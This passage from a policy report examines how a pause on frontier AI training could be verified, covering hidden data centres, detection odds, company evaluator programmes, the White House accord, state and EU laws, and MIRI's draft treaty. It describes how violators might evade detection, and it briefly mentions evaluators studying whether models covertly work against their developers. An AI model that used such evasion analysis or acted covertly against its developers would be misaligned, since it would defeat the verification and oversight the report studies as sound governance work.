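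The evidence for this limit is thin. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test doesn't show how well the program would detect 7-megawatt sites, the size used in the example of a run split among 20 data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

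Scher and Thiergart think governments could have visual and infrared monitoring working in less than a year. They warn that pictures are unlikely to show whether a data centre runs AI. Infrared images may at least show whether it is in use, because chips that run and need cooling around the clock can keep a building's temperature within a narrow range.

Epoch AI has done the main public work on locating large data centres. Its researchers find candidates in public sources and confirm the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it has identified hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. The public has no confirmed location for most of the other 85%, though these chips are not necessarily secret, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

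A site can be easier to spot during construction than afterwards. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Its waste heat would probably be visible from above only in shallow, calm water. But the builder would need pressure vessels from a few well-known shipyards and a power cable that perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Technicians would also need repeated access to the chips to fix faulty connections. Teague and colleagues therefore think a violator is more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building.

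### Electricity, money and building records

A training cluster draws about the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A power company would notice a new customer with a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could not tell from the load alone whether the customer was training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt cluster is hidden among millions of ordinary businesses, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records.

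Power records are more useful when combined with pictures. A small warehouse that uses 10 megawatts needs an explanation, even though neither the building nor the load is suspicious on its own.

At $40,000 per H100-equivalent, 10,000 chips cost $400 million, enough for investigators to notice. A frontier developer might hide a $40 million purchase of 1,000 chips among its normal orders. An auditor can also ask whether the stated purpose of the computing is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

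Epoch AI has traced far more chips to owners than to buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company and another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures need some caution, because 15.7 million was also Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

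Construction and supplier records can reveal a site even if its chips came from old stock, because a large data centre also needs specialised power and cooling equipment. These records are less useful for finding a data centre that comes ready-made in a container, which needs little building work. An undeclared cluster could also be inside a declared building. The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their designs, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

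### Intelligence and challenge inspections

Intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking, so the number of people who know about a site may matter more than its size. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

Intercepting internet traffic helps less when training takes place at one site, because the chips exchange their updates over the site's internal network. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from the cooling equipment of an underground data centre. An agency has to place them near the site, so it can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

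Inspectors can visit a site of any size if they know where it is. Rahman expects that a visit to one small site could yield evidence about the rest of the training run. He recommends coordinating inspections of all the suspected sites, so that the others cannot carry on after one is inspected.

He also cites a precedent, writing that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Eighteen was the most inspections the New START treaty allowed each country in a year, and the visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The inspectors went to declared sites, so this is weak evidence that rival powers would let each other search for secret ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention does let a member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

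Eighteen visits a year is still a useful measure of how much inspection two rivals have accepted. At that rate, visiting every data centre above 10 megawatts once would take between

335 ÷ 18 ≈ 19 years and 1,325 ÷ 18 ≈ 74 years.

Other evidence therefore has to narrow the list to a few addresses first. A national regulator inspecting domestic companies could make many more visits.

### Six layers of verification

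Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways, or "layers", of verifying an agreement. The layers cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, including chips that one organisation controls across many sites. In principle, each layer could check both declared and undeclared activity.

Most of the technical equipment works only on chips that the verifier already knows about. A power sensor in a declared data centre cannot detect a cluster in another town. Baker and colleagues therefore add other methods, such as chip tracking, to find hidden sites.

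| Layer | What it could do about undeclared sites | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Stop chips from running work that breaks the rules | Not secure enough yet; owners may have to replace millions of chips |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Little alone; needs tamper-proof servers that block banned work, or chip tracking | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
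| Sensors for power and other signals | Little alone; needs the same additions | Engineers could fit them to existing chips, but some methods remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Bring in reports from staff | Ready for use, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistent accounts | Available at short notice, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Search without the developer's cooperation | Already in use for other purposes, with uncertain results |

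Baker and colleagues describe readiness only in general terms, without estimates in months. They expect the three layers that depend on people to be available first, while the technical ones need more research, testing and manufacturing. If a pause began soon, the search for undeclared sites would therefore depend mainly on people.

They treat satellite pictures, financial audits and inspections only as supplements, because a determined violator could get around them. But evading these checks may involve more people. For example, a developer that hired one of the few companies that build underwater data centres would have to trust that company's staff.

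Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the kind of violation least likely to be detected, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check.

### One large site or many small ones

A developer that splits a training run among many small sites avoids the clues that a large site would give, but more people could then report the run. Rahman notes that a small team could run one secure facility, whereas hundreds of sites would need a large workforce.

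Suppose that somebody discovers any given site with probability p each month. The site stays secret for that month with probability 1 − p. If there are n site-months (the number of sites multiplied by the number of months) and discoveries are independent, the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In Rahman's simulation, a developer needs 101 sites, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s, to match the training compute of GPT-4. It needs 625 to match Llama 3.1. If p is 0.1%, the chances of discovery within a year are

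101 sites: 1 − 0.999^(101 × 12) ≈ 70%

625 sites: 1 − 0.999^(625 × 12) ≈ 99.9%.

The second figure is slightly above 99.9%. The chance passes 50% after about seven months with 101 sites, and after just over a month with 625. Rahman allows about two years for such runs, so the verifier would probably find a site long before the model was finished.

However, the result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured. If the risk were 0.1% per year, instead of per month as in the earlier example, the chance of finding at least one site within a year would be about 10% with 101 sites and 46% with 625.

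### Shared secrecy and protecting states

The formula also assumes that one site's secrecy says nothing about another's. In practice, the sites may share a contractor, a cover story or a group of carefully chosen technicians. Suppose there is an even chance that the operation is careless, with a monthly risk of 0.2% per site, or so well guarded that the risk is zero. The average risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of discovering at least one of the 625 sites within a year becomes

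0.5 × (1 − 0.998^7,500) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 50%.

Adding sites cannot raise this above 50%, because the same precautions protect all of them. Shared arrangements can also help the verifier. If one contractor supplies every site, a list of its deliveries could expose the whole run.

A state that protects the training run can lower the risk of detection at every site. It can refuse entry to inspectors, withhold power records and imprison informants, much as the Soviet government shielded the German army's secret schools from the Allied control commission. If this cut the monthly risk to 0.001% per site, the chance of finding at least one of the 625 sites within a year would be 7%.

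Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups, but low in effectiveness against states. He rates challenge inspections as moderately effective against both. That rating seems too high where a state can keep inspectors out, unless the agreement treats refusal itself as a violation.

State protection also makes the six layers less independent than they look. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work depend on people who know about the run, and a state could limit that knowledge to a small group and keep them under surveillance. Baker and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the size of AI teams, since OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But they expect AI to take over some engineering work, which would leave fewer people who could reveal a run.

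### The size at which enforcement fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips within the monitoring system, and finding existing chips outside it. For each task, they ask how small a violation can be before the available measures stop working. They call this size the "enforcement breaking point".

A comparison of eight proposals concludes that, as the permitted amount of computing falls, the search for hidden chips fails first. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but does not suddenly stop working, and new chips come from only a few factories. A hidden site, however, becomes harder to distinguish from an ordinary building as it shrinks. Two of the eight proposals include no measures for finding such sites.

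Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were trying to hide them. If somebody were, they could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s do about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP per day, so during a one-year pause they could do

3.4 × 10^23 × 365 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

A site near the limit of satellite detection could therefore finish a frontier-scale run within a year. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could do ten times as much computation in that time. Even the smaller site would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP after three days, so outside evidence alone isn't enough to enforce such a low limit.

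Koopmanschap and Barten also try to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster. They think researchers could eventually trace all but about a million chips to their owners. A million H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in three days, so that limit is not reassuring, though one developer is unlikely to have all the untraced chips.

Chip tracking would make the search easier. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow, so the verifier would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement.

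But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Even at threefold per year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 3,300 in a year and 1,100 in two years. By then, the site might need no more cooling equipment than a hospital. Restrictions on research could slow this decline, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open by how much.

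## What a company pledge, a national law and a treaty can each reach

A verifier who suspects a building contains a hidden training run needs permission to look inside. If the pause is a company's promise, only the company can give that permission, and only for premises it controls. A law can force companies to hand over records, but the regulator's power to enter buildings usually ends at the border. A treaty can let one country's inspectors into another. A verifier could use parts of the pledges and laws of 2026, although none of them was written to enforce a pause.

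### Anthropic's outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR accepts no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

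Embedded evaluators' access could help check a pause. Anthropic mentions compute and training information as examples of what it can't publish, and says it gives evaluators deep access instead. An evaluator who could see how the company was using its chips would probably notice a large run that was supposed to have stopped, even on rented hardware. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can verify whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

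METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without customer data, it could not tell whether a partner was collecting Claude's answers to train another model. If "architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR would have to estimate training compute from chip-hours rather than from parameters and tokens. METR would see nothing of an affiliate or partner with its own computer systems.

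Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is both an evaluator and a business partner. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Critics of private auditors worry about this kind of tie, though it doesn't make Accenture dependent on Anthropic. They point to conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to do the auditing.

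### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but none of their tasks involves counting chips or looking for training at affiliates, partner firms or foreign sites. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

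The rules on Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff would seriously hinder checks on a pause. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who knew about a hidden run would be very unlikely to ask the employer's permission to report it. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

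OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and did not mention the promise.

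Time also limits what outside investigators can check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had six days on site. The team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it rated well below that of human researchers.

Altman's pledge shrank within about nine weeks, and the only visible consequence for OpenAI was criticism. A pledge to pause could shrink the same way.

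### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team test the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems.

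According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The text makes each company responsible for "its own technology" and does not mention affiliates, partners or foreign sites. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that was breaking a pause, as long as its safeguards worked.

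Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Microsoft, which trains its own large models, is not a signatory. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Companies that agreed to pause could still build on the accord by also asking their auditors whether any training covered by the pause is continuing anywhere in the group.

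### What state and European laws could compel

California's SB 53 would give a verifier some records. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. It also bans materially false statements about whether a company is following its own safety framework, so a developer that had written a pause into its framework could not lawfully lie about keeping it.

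However, the developer could change the framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a changed version with its reasons, so it might restart training and tell the public a month later. The law gives the state no right to enter a data centre. According to Lawfare, New York's similar RAISE Act has the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53's stricter duties, so neither would cover most new firms founded by a developer's former staff.

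A lawsuit can make a company disclose more than it would in a routine report. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim the court has not yet tested. In such a case, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, powers that OpenAI's assessors lack.

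Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits, but only from 2028. If the auditors check each developer against its own safety framework, they could also check compliance with a pause written into that framework. An annual audit is too slow to stop a three-month training run, though it could expose one afterwards.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026, when it could start enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand any information it needs to check compliance, including technical documents, which for the largest models include the amount of training compute. It can also test a model, ask for access to its source code, and order a company to withdraw it from the EU market.

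The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Supplying incomplete information is itself an offence, which is especially useful to a verifier because the Commission can fine a developer for leaving a site off a list even if every entry is true.

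These powers cover companies anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU. But the Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover a secret model that a developer used only internally. The rules on general-purpose models also don't give the Commission the right to enter a data centre.

Two American bills would cover more internal models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explain that the FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of using models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that had, unprompted, shown they could greatly speed up AI research.

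According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants an agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aircraft need approval from the US aviation regulator. Such an agency would have power over releases, but to enforce a pause it would need a separate power over training, because a developer hiding a model would not submit it for approval.

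### MIRI's draft treaty

A treaty could cover everyone who trains AI models, so it would matter much less which companies belonged to which group. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI set out a more detailed plan, which is the draft treaty Rahman used in his simulation. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

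The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s do about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP per day, so a single unmonitored site would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach the approval rule's threshold of 10^22. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban far more than the approval rule, which a small lab could break using chips it was allowed to keep.

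Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Members could also ask for challenge inspections of suspected sites, as Aaron Scher explained in a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

The treaty would restrict research as well as training. Without the research restrictions, better methods would make the 16-chip limit too loose within a few years, and eventually the limit would have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance with the research restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. In his talk, Scher described this as one of the plan's weak points.

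Members would first restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join. They could then impose sanctions and finally disrupt those countries' AI work. A violation by the United States or China would be much harder to deal with, because the agreement depends on both. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who feared a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

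| Regime | Whom it binds | Records | Entry | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company that made it | Whatever it agrees to show | Its offices, for invited evaluators | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Six companies | Whatever each gives its auditor | By agreement | No set penalty |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with stricter duties for large ones | Safety framework, incident reports, risk summaries | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
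| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Technical documents and other information on compliance | Access to the model, not the building | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, withdrawal from the market |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Member states, which must bind everyone on their territory | Location, production and use of chips | Monitored facilities and suspected sites | Sanctions, then disruption |

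Governments are a long way from such a treaty. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Neither limits training or gives either country a right to inspect the other.

### How much regime is warranted

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to be global to work. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Checking one company's pause therefore does little on its own to prevent superintelligence.

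A pause can have smaller goals, though. OpenAI stopped training in 2026 to repair its own security, which did not require China to stop too. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, so they see some value in partial steps. A narrow pause may also need less verification, since rivals still training would probably overtake a slow, hidden run.

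Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They favour preparing for it, partly because an unprepared government might react to a crisis with crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They recommend, among other things, developing technology to verify agreements between parties that don't trust each other. If slowing down became necessary, they would set a threshold for dangerous automation of AI research. Companies that crossed it would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

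This would be less disruptive than a halt but could be harder to verify, because the chips would keep running and the researchers would keep working, and a verifier would have to judge what they were working on. MIRI objects that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that chips become harder to track as they spread. Preparation is enough only if the warning comes early and governments act on it.

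Other critics worry about the powers themselves. Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating regulatory bodies or powers that are likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers. They reply that an unchecked race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. As safeguards, they suggest narrow powers, shared control between countries and transparency. Their reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence could arrive soon.

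The powers also differ in how many people they affect. Counting chips in large data centres mostly affects companies, while a research ban would limit what thousands of scientists may study and publish. In the United States, the ban would also face a free-speech challenge. A short pause probably would not need the ban. If methods improve threefold per year, they improve by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, and a regulator could offset that by setting the training limit somewhat lower at the start.
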